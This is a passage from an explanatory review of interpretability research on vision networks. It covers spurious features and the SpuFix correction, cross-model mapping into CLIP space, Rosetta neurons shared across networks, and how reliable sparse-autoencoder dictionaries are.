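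Analyzing each class separately helps to find features that occur in only some of the class's photographs. For example, the bird feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and one component responds to it. Singla and Feizi had earlier examined the five most important single neurons for each class. For hummingbirds, these neurons responded to similar photographs, and the search did not find the feeder.

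For each of the 128 components with the most variation, Neuhaus and colleagues also generated an image by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to maximise $\alpha_l$, up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 30. They used a robust network because this procedure produces meaningless noise in a standard one. They then kept the ten components whose images received the highest probability for the class. If such an image shows a feeder but no bird and still gets a high probability for "hummingbird", the feeder is probably harmful.

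A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps of the regions that contributed most. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images contained it, and the heat maps mostly fell outside the object. The researcher spent about 13 hours on all 1,000 classes and marked 337 components. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, from 233 classes.

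### Whether the same photographs mislead other networks

If other networks use the same features, photographs that show a feature without the object should mislead them too. To test this, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. They chose 100 of the features, each from a different class, and ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$. They took 75 photographs from the top of each ranking, keeping only those that two people agreed showed the feature but not the object. For each photograph, at least two of four classifiers (the robust ResNet-50 and three standard convolutional networks) also had to predict the class.

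Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a classifier assigns a higher class probability to a random test photograph of the class than to a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A classifier that recognises the object itself should score close to 1. The following figures are averages over the 100 classes.

| Training | Networks | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels, adversarial | 2 | 0.630–0.651 |
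| ImageNet only, not adversarial | 23 | 0.748–0.882 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 22 | 0.845–0.921 |
| ImageNet-21k, no further training | 14 | 0.808–0.951 |
| Semi-supervised on large collections, then ImageNet | 10 | 0.804–0.924 |
| Captions or hidden patches on large collections, then ImageNet | 6 | 0.858–0.919 |

ImageNet-21k is larger than ImageNet and has many more classes, including some for spurious features such as flags and bird feeders. A ViT-Base trained on ImageNet alone scored 0.850. The same architecture scored 0.931 after training on ImageNet-21k and 0.917 after further training on ImageNet. But pretraining on ImageNet-21k didn't help the transformer DeiT-III Small, which scored 0.851 without it and 0.845 with it.

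Because every selected photograph had already misled at least one standard network, the results exaggerate how widely the features transfer. The scores of networks not used in the selection are more informative, and these were also well below 1, including 0.851 for a standard ResNet-50. The robust network's low score also partly reflects the selection, since the photographs were ranked using its own components.

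A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC compares probabilities, not final predictions. For the class "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, a large ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93. It still classified more than 70% of the photographs as "quill", though none of them contained a quill.

### Subtracting the component

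The correction, SpuFix, doesn't require retraining. If $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$, the new score is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}.$$

In the two-neuron example, if the first component is spurious, the score falls from 7 to 4.2. SpuFix leaves negative contributions unchanged. Since $\alpha_l$ measures the difference from the class average, SpuFix caps a spurious feature's contribution at that average instead of deleting the feature. A hummingbird photographed without a feeder can still score lower than one photographed with one.

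In the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the lost accuracy came from correct answers that relied on spurious features. Some test photographs labelled "puck", for example, show no puck after cropping.

Neuhaus and colleagues had selected the test photographs using the same components they used in the correction, which could have inflated the gain. They therefore collected 30 more photographs of bird feeders, canals and American flags without using any network. The robust ResNet-50 gave the associated class ("hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole") for 21 of them before the correction and 7 after it.

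### Matching the component in another network

To apply SpuFix to a second network, Neuhaus and colleagues ran the training images of class $k$ through both networks. The robust network gives each image $x_s$ a value $\alpha_l(x_s)$, which measures how strongly the spurious component is present. The second network gives a weighted vector $\tilde\psi_k(x_s)$. The matched direction is the direction of length one along which the second network's vectors have the highest covariance with the robust network's values:

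$$b_l = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_l(x_s)\,\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)}{\big\|\sum_s \alpha_l(x_s)\,\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\big\|}.$$

Suppose a class has three training images with $\alpha$ values of 2, −1 and −1. In the second network, one unit differs from its average by 2, −1 and −1 on these images, and another by 0, 1 and −1. Multiplying each difference by the image's $\alpha$ and summing gives 6 for the first unit and 0 for the second, so the matched direction is (1, 0), the first unit alone. If a class has several spurious components, their matched directions may overlap, so the method fits them jointly before subtracting their positive contributions. It doesn't require anyone to inspect the second network's features or add new labels.

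The match depends on correlation, so it can include legitimate evidence. If hummingbirds hover more often at feeders, a unit for hovering birds could also follow the values 2, −1 and −1. The matched direction would then be (0.71, 0.71), and the correction would weaken both features.

The last column below is the share of the network's shortfall from a perfect AUC that the correction removed.

| Network and training | AUC | With SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy | Shortfall removed |
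|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, source of the components | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 36% |
| Another robust ResNet-50 | 0.651 | 0.764 | 57.9% → 57.2% | 32% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | unchanged, 81.2% | 6% |
| Standard ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | unchanged, 82.8% | 19% |
| VOLO-D5, a transformer trained on labels | 0.882 | 0.907 | unchanged, 87.1% | 21% |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% → 85.9% | 10% |
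| ViT-Large, CLIP then ImageNet | 0.912 | 0.914 | unchanged, 88.2% | 2% |

Removing the spurious feature from other classifiers is an example of transfer by mapping, applied to single features. It worked almost as well in the second robust ResNet-50 as in the network where the researchers had found the components. This would be less surprising if the two networks shared part of their training. The effect was much smaller in most other networks, possibly because their matched directions fit the features poorly or because other features in the photographs also cause errors.

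Still, SpuFix raised the mean AUC of nearly every network with an ImageNet classifier and lowered none, so the matched directions probably capture some information about the spurious feature. Repeating the correction with random directions would show how much of the gain depends on the match. The check with 30 independently collected photographs covered only the original robust network. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet-21k have the same reported scores with and without SpuFix.

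### Which objectives the experiments cover

Neuhaus and colleagues tested networks trained on labels, with either ordinary or adversarial training. They also tested networks pretrained on captions (CLIP) or on filling in hidden patches, and semi-supervised networks, which learned partly from labels that another network had assigned. "SSL" in some of these networks' names stands for semi-supervised learning, not self-supervised learning. The CLIP and hidden-patch networks all had ImageNet classifiers when tested. The study did not test frozen self-supervised encoders such as SimCLR or DINO with only a linear classifier on top, or CLIP models that classify by comparing images with text.

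In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used single neurons of a robust ResNet-50 to rank the photographs of each class by how strongly they showed its spurious features. CLIP models that classify with text lost unusually little accuracy on photographs without those features. Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the same image encoder using ImageNet labels. The CLIP rows in Neuhaus and colleagues' results may therefore reflect ImageNet's labels as much as CLIP's features.

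Wang and colleagues also transferred a correction without matching directions between networks. They retrained only the classification layers of five networks, including self-supervised and adversarially trained ones, on the 100 training photographs per class that least activated the robust network's spurious neurons. The difference in accuracy between photographs with and without the spurious features fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random photographs didn't have this effect. This method uses the robust network only to select photographs, so the other networks don't need to have matching features in a particular place.

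### Training set or training method

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features come mainly from the training set, not from failures in training. The improvement after pretraining on ImageNet-21k supports this, because a network that has to distinguish flags from flagpoles can't treat them as the same. However, ImageNet-21k adds both images and more detailed labels, so the comparison doesn't show which helps.

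Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 89 networks, all of which were less accurate on photographs without the spurious features. They computed this drop in accuracy for each of 357 classes, and the drops had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. The drops also varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between networks. But every network classified the same twenty photographs in each class, the ten with the strongest spurious features and the ten with the weakest. If the ten with the weakest features also happened to show smaller or blurrier objects, all the networks would do worse on them, whatever features they used. Nearly all the networks had also trained on ImageNet, so the experiment varied the training method far more than the data.

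The training objective also affects how much a classifier relies on backgrounds, even when the data and architecture are fixed. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) compared standard ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s with 20 adversarially trained ones on images in which the object's background had been replaced with one from either the same class or a random class. A standard ResNet-50 was 9.7% less accurate with random backgrounds than with same-class backgrounds, while one adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 was 18.9% less accurate. Measured in percentage points, the drop was larger than for the standard networks in nine of the ten networks with $\ell_2$ training, but in only five of the ten with per-pixel training.

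A linear model shows why a robust network might rely more on backgrounds. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can change a prediction $\theta \cdot x$ by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$. Suppose one feature describes the object, another describes the background, and the two always have the same value in the training images. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical predictions. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an attacker can move the first prediction by 0.2 but the second by only 0.14, so adversarial training favours using both features. An attack that can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move either prediction by 0.2, which removes this advantage. In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training discarded faint features, but a background is usually not faint.

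The data therefore seem to determine which associations a network can learn, while the objective changes how much the network relies on them. Examining a robust network is a good way to find large, visible spurious features such as backgrounds, but it can't reveal a faint pattern that a standard network uses and adversarial training has removed.

### Reading other networks through CLIP's space

SpuFix maps one feature at a time. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, instead mapped a network's whole output vector into CLIP's space, where it can be compared with text. If $f(x)$ is the network's vector for an image and $g(x)$ is CLIP's, they fitted

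$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \|W f(x) + b - g(x)\|^2$$

on ImageNet photographs. The networks included standard and robust ResNets, transformers trained on labels, and self-supervised networks trained with SimCLR, MoCo and DINO.

After mapping, a network can classify images from the class names alone, as CLIP does. Self-supervised transformers, though trained without labels, were 85% accurate at choosing among 17 broad categories of ImageNet objects. Most networks named colours better than the CLIP model did. They were barely better than guessing at recognising digits, so the map doesn't give a network every ability that CLIP has.

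The self-supervised result shows that a linear map can extract these categories, but not that the encoder represents them as CLIP does. The map was trained to predict CLIP's vectors for a very large number of photographs, and it can combine any encoder features that help. Moayeri and colleagues also fitted the map directly to ImageNet labels, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on tasks related to ImageNet and lowered it by about 11 on unrelated ones.

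They also sent one network's mapped vectors through another network's classification layer and often kept much of the second network's accuracy. This transplants the entire representation, as stitching does at the last layer. They didn't remove or strengthen a single concept and check whether the original network's answer changed. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe in words the features behind a classifier's decision, which also reads information out of the network.

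The map does suggest a way to intervene. If $t$ is CLIP's vector for the text "a bird feeder", then

$$t \cdot (W f(x) + b) = (W^\top t) \cdot f(x) + t \cdot b,$$

so $W^\top t$ is the direction in the original network along which the match with the text rises fastest. Researchers could subtract that direction from a self-supervised encoder's output and measure whether "hummingbird" becomes less likely for the feeder photographs in Spurious ImageNet. They would also need to check photographs of hummingbirds without feeders, because CLIP's vector for the text may itself partly encode the birds.

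## Neurons that recur across objectives and model sizes

Moayeri and colleagues fitted a map to translate a network's whole output vector, and Neuhaus and colleagues fitted one for a single direction. No map would be needed for neurons that respond to the same things in differently trained networks. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched for such neurons in networks trained on labels, on captions and on images alone.

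### Pairing neurons that respond alike

The search runs the same images through two networks and records every neuron's activation at every location, after resampling the maps to a common size. It then computes the correlation between each neuron $u$ in one network and each neuron $v$ in the other:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} \frac{a_u(i,t)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{a_v(i,t)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

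Here $a_u(i,t)$ is the activation of $u$ at location $t$ in image $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations, and $N$ is the total number of locations across all images. Two neurons whose activations rise and fall in proportion score 1, even if one has much larger activations. The search covers all layers, so a neuron's partner can be at a different depth.

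In its strictest form, the search keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. Take these invented correlations for two networks with three neurons each:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The search matches $a_1$ with $b_1$. It leaves $a_2$ unmatched because $a_2$ correlates most with $b_1$, which correlates more with $a_1$. It also matches $a_3$ with $b_3$, even though their correlation is only 0.25, because the rule sets no minimum. Matched neurons therefore don't necessarily respond in nearly the same way.

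### Shared neurons in encoders and image generators

The 2023 search covered five encoders: a ResNet-50 trained on labels, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained with DINO, a masked autoencoder, and a CLIP ResNet-50. It compared them with BigGAN and two versions of StyleGAN, which are generative adversarial networks (GANs) that turn a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. A GAN generated 1,600 images, the encoders processed them, and the researchers kept pairs of GAN and encoder neurons that were each among the other's five best matches. To find neurons common to all the encoders, they looked for GAN neurons with a match in every encoder.

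Grouping units with nearly identical responses typically left about 50 concepts. That is a small number for networks of this size, since a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last stage alone. For pictures of the tench, a fish, the concepts included the fish itself, a person's head, hand and shirt, and properties such as contours, shading and skin tone.

The method matches neurons in different encoders only indirectly, through the GAN. If a neuron in CLIP and a neuron in DINO each have a correlation of 0.7 with the same GAN unit, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Matched neurons can also respond to something other than the concept they seem to detect. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, the matched units in StyleGAN-XL and the DINO ResNet were both active where the tongue would normally be, so they may respond to the surroundings in which tongues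 usually appear.

The researchers used the matched units to edit generated pictures. They chose a target for a unit's activation map and adjusted the latent code until the map came close to it. Lowering the activations of one or two units emptied a glass of beer, reduced the water in a fountain or removed the food from a plate. Raising the activations of others added a tongue to a dog. When the targets were an encoder's activations for a photograph of a dog, a GAN trained on cats produced a cat in the dog's pose.

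The edits show that matched units are useful for controlling the generator, but they don't isolate the effect of a single unit, because a new latent code can change every other unit too. The researchers changed the latent code because overwriting units directly produced visible flaws in large GANs. They didn't edit the encoders, so the results don't show what the matched units do there.

### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

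The 2023 method failed with diffusion models, which usually generate a picture in many steps. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used newer, one-step diffusion transformers and studied how the number of matches changes with network size. Their encoders were OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The networks had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and 40,000 to 600,000 MLP neurons. Each encoder processed 50,000 pictures generated by a diffusion model of similar size, and the researchers kept only pairs of neurons that were each other's best match.

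The number of matches followed a power law,

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two networks and $c$ depends on the model families. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for all the families, and language models with up to 30 billion parameters gave similar values. An exponent below 1 means that the matches increase more slowly than the neurons. From the smallest vision networks to the largest, the number of neurons grows 15-fold, with these effects:

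| Exponent | Matches multiply by | Shared fraction falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 26% of its earlier value |
| 0.6 | 5.1 | 34% |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 44% |

Suppose 4,000 of a small network's 40,000 neurons, or 10%, have a partner. If the number of neurons with a partner grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, about 20,000 of a large network's 600,000 neurons, or 3.4%, would have one. The large network would then give researchers more neurons to study whose findings might carry over to another network. But a neuron chosen for some other reason, such as its effect on an error, would be only about a third as likely to have a partner in the large network as in the small one.

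These counts always compare networks of similar size, so they don't show whether a neuron in a small network has a counterpart in a large one. The power law is fitted to only three model sizes for DINOv2 and five each for Pixio and OpenCLIP, and the largest sizes use different families of diffusion model from the smaller ones. A good fit to three points is weak evidence for the exact form of the curve, although the fall in the shared fraction is consistent across families.

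In checks by Dravid and colleagues, untrained networks had very few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. Shuffling the locations in one trained network, so that the activations no longer referred to the same parts of the same images, left only about 20 to 100 matches. Competition is unlikely to explain why the share of matched neurons falls with size, though larger networks might contain more near-copies of each neuron, which would compete for the same partner. Accepting pairs that weren't each other's best match raised the counts but left the exponents well below 1.

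Another check matched neurons between two encoders, a Base OpenCLIP and a Base DINOv2, using either real photographs or generated images. Generated images gave about 93% as many matches as photographs, and about 80% of all the pairs found appeared in both sets. This means that about 86 of every 100 matches found with photographs also appeared with generated images. This check is useful for comparing objectives because it matches OpenCLIP and DINOv2 neurons to each other without a generator in between.

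The Rosetta studies can't isolate the effect of the objective because neither matched neurons between vision networks that differed only in their random seeds. They also didn't include adversarially trained networks, whose features may overlap differently.

DINOv3 was the exception to this pattern, as its number of matches with the diffusion models didn't rise steadily with size. Its training adds a constraint that keeps some statistics of its intermediate activations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are distributed over neurons. If they are right, a change in the objective can affect how many neurons a network shares with others, even from one version of a method to the next.

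### Whether the shared neurons are easier to interpret

Dravid and colleagues also found that the shared neurons become more selective as networks grow. They gave the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active in each, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all the images. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the proportion of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged to have a single feature rose with network size among the shared neurons and fell among the others.

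GPT-5.4's judgements were tested by having it predict which of ten new images strongly activated a neuron. Five did, and the other five activated it weakly. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so its descriptions are informative. But they cover only a neuron's strongest activations, which can be misleading, as with CLIP's "Ghana" neuron. The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how broad a feature may be. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a feature and two if it doesn't.

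### A model of limited capacity

To explain both trends, Dravid and colleagues propose that features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by how much they help reduce the loss, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, the ratio of the variation in its best neuron that comes from the feature to the variation that comes from everything else. At a score of 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the variation.

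The network then distributes isolation so as to solve

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a noisy neuron helps more than purifying a clean one. In the model, the uncertainty (variance) about a feature after reading its neuron is $1/(1+s_r)$. Raising the score from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty, while raising it from 9 to 10 reduces it only from 1/10 to 1/11. The best solution is

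$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest.

With $\beta = 2$ and a cutoff of 10, the most important feature gets a score of 99, the fifth gets 3, the ninth gets 0.23, and everything from the tenth onwards stays mixed with other features. If a feature has a score of $s$ in both networks, the expected correlation between its neurons is $s/(1+s)$. That is 0.75 for the fifth feature and 0.19 for the ninth, so the search is much more likely to find the fifth. If a match requires a score of at least 2, five features qualify.

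With a little over four times as many neurons, the cutoff rises to 20 and eleven features qualify, roughly double the previous number. The features that already had clean neurons now have cleaner ones, and the fifth feature's score rises from 3 to 15. In general, the number of matches grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ from 2 down to 1.4.

The model assumes that a network always represents more features than it has neurons, so some features are always left to mix. It also assumes that each network mixes the less important features in its own way, and that two matched networks rank features in the same order because they learned from similar data. The shared ranking is the hardest assumption to defend when the objectives differ. Printed words, for example, may be more useful for matching captions than for filling in hidden patches. Two networks could then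 both represent printed words, but only one might have a neuron that responds only to them.

The exponent alone is weak support for the model, because nobody has measured $\beta$ independently and any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of $\beta$. The rise in selectivity is better evidence, since the model predicts it without further adjustment. Dravid and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks with the predicted isolation scores and recovered the expected exponents. This confirms that the search can detect such a pattern, but not that training produces it in real networks.

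### Looking for shared features in learned dictionaries

A neuron with no counterpart in another network may still contain shared features, mixed in a way specific to its own network. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate such mixtures. But SAEs trained separately on two networks produce unrelated lists of features, which researchers would again have to match. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes an alternative, the Universal SAE (Thasarathan and colleagues, 2025), in which SAEs are trained jointly on several vision networks to make the features the networks share easier to analyse.

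Joint training makes comparison easier, but correlated concepts can still be confused. If nearly every beach photograph in the training set contains both sand and sea, one dictionary entry could stand for sand in one network and sea in another and reconstruct both networks' activations fairly well. Photographs of deserts and of open water would separate the two concepts.

Ro and colleagues tested whether an SAE feature responds to the content of its own patch or to the whole image, which can be measured without naming the feature. They trained SAEs on the last layer of three CLIP transformers. They cropped an image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch, and compared where a feature was active in the area both crops shared. The score is the average distance that activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid. If a feature's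 only active patch moves by three patches on a 13×13 grid, the score is $3/(13\sqrt{2})$, or 0.16. A feature tied to local content would stay on the same object and score close to zero.

Most features had low scores, with separate peaks at high scores. Ro and colleagues then removed either the low-scoring or the high-scoring features from CLIP's activations and fitted linear models to classify images, outline objects and estimate depth. They conclude that the low-scoring features carry fine spatial detail and the high-scoring ones carry information about the whole scene. Because they removed features, their results are evidence about what the models' predictions depend on as well as what the features respond to.

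Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared where networks trained with different objectives hold information. They connected each image encoder to the language model Gemma-2-2B through a trained linear map, then read the image tokens with a sparse autoencoder that had learned its features from text. For features that named an object in the picture, they checked whether the most active token lay inside the box around that object.

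| Encoder | Training | Top token inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 20.1% |
| I-JEPA | images only | 70.2% |
| DINOv2 | images only | 92.7% |

They attribute the difference to the objectives. CLIP's loss uses one vector for the whole image, so nothing in it directly rewards keeping information about a cat at the cat's own patches. But the encoders also differ in training data, and the language model affects the result, since CLIP's score was noticeably higher with a larger version of Gemma. CLIP's outlier tokens may also contribute, because they store information about the whole image at background patches.

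The researchers also edited single image tokens, subtracting the text SAE's direction for an object or adding the direction for another. The language model then described the scene without the object, or with the other object in its place. This improved removal by 35% and replacement by 47% over the best method that used only visual features. However, the researchers made these edits inside the language model, after the encoder had finished, so they don't test how CLIP or DINOv2 uses the same concepts internally.

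### How reliable the dictionaries are

A feature that appears in DINOv2's dictionary but not in CLIP's could reflect the training objective or an accident of the two SAEs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) lists several known ways an SAE can misrepresent a concept. An SAE can split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, or merge two concepts that usually occur together. If CLIP's SAE had one feature for striped bellies and DINOv2's had separate features for stripes and bellies, comparing single features could show a difference that doesn't exist between the networks themselves.

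Klotz and colleagues therefore matched each labelled concept to a group of up to three features, and counted the concept as present when any of them was active. They trained SAEs on the output vectors of CLIP and DINOv2 for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. To test whether the matched features really followed the concept, they used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. One bird's plain breast became spotted, for example, or an umbrella disappeared from a street. Their score is

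$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the share of pairs in which the matched group switches on minus the share in which it switches off, for the added and the removed concept respectively. Suppose the group for "spotted" switches on in 40 of 100 pairs and off in 5, while the group for "plain" switches off in 30 and on in 5. The score is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, as they should. Some established measures failed this check. One, which gives higher scores to features that respond to similar images, scored trained and untrained SAEs almost the same, and another scored untrained SAEs higher than trained ones.

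Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. The clearest case was a common type of SAE trained on CLIP's vectors for birds. Its match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, while its response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more features that happen to correlate with a label. A long list of apparent matches between two networks could be misleading for the same reason.

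Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested SAEs on networks with three different objectives. One language model read captions of image patches together with a feature's activations and wrote an explanation of the feature. The same model then used the explanation to predict the activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. These are the averages for a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

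| Type of SAE | DINOv2 (images only) | ViT (labels) | SigLIP (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| TopK | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The ranking of the networks by how easily their features can be explained depends on the type of SAE. The caption-trained network's features are the easiest to explain with a vanilla SAE but the hardest with a matching pursuit SAE. A study that used only one type could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the training objective.

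All these SAEs reconstructed the activations well, so reconstruction error wouldn't have revealed the problem. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the usual measures of interpretability hardly agreed with one another or with their own score. In a small survey with 16 participants and two features, their score correlated with people's results at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. In the vanilla SAEs, about half of all features were active at any patch, which is far from sparse, so their scores may be weak evidence about better-trained dictionaries.

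Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found SAE features unstable or fragile, though their own experiments don't test stability. If the features are unstable, researchers comparing objectives need to control for the random seeds of the SAEs as well as those of the networks. They would have to train at least two SAEs with different seeds on the same network and count how many features reappear.

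### Similar activations and similar effects

Even a perfect correlation between two neurons doesn't show that they have the same function. Suppose a neuron in each of two networks has an activation of 2 for any striped animal. In the first network, later layers add 0.5 points to the "zebra" score for each unit of activation, so zeroing the neuron lowers the score by 1. In the second, they add 0.05 points per unit, so zeroing the neuron lowers the score by only 0.1. The second network might recognise zebras mainly by their shape.

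Neither *Rosetta Neurons* nor the later work of Dravid and colleagues reports zeroing matched neurons in two encoders and comparing the effects. The closest 2026 experiment, in language models, measured one shared neuron's activations without changing them and found that they identified JavaScript code almost perfectly.

The missing test would be straightforward to run on OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Researchers could fit the same kind of linear classifier to both models, zero matched neurons in groups, as Prince and colleagues did with face units, and check whether the same categories lose accuracy. They would need to repeat this with equally active unmatched neurons, and with pairs of networks that differ only in their random seeds.

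Matching by correlation can also miss neurons that have the same function. For example, the register neurons of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 both produce outlier tokens, but the locations of these tokens are unstable. Ro and colleagues found that shifting the crop by a single patch was enough to move CLIP's outliers. Two register neurons that are active at different patches of the same photograph would have a low correlation, so a search for Rosetta neurons would probably not pair them.
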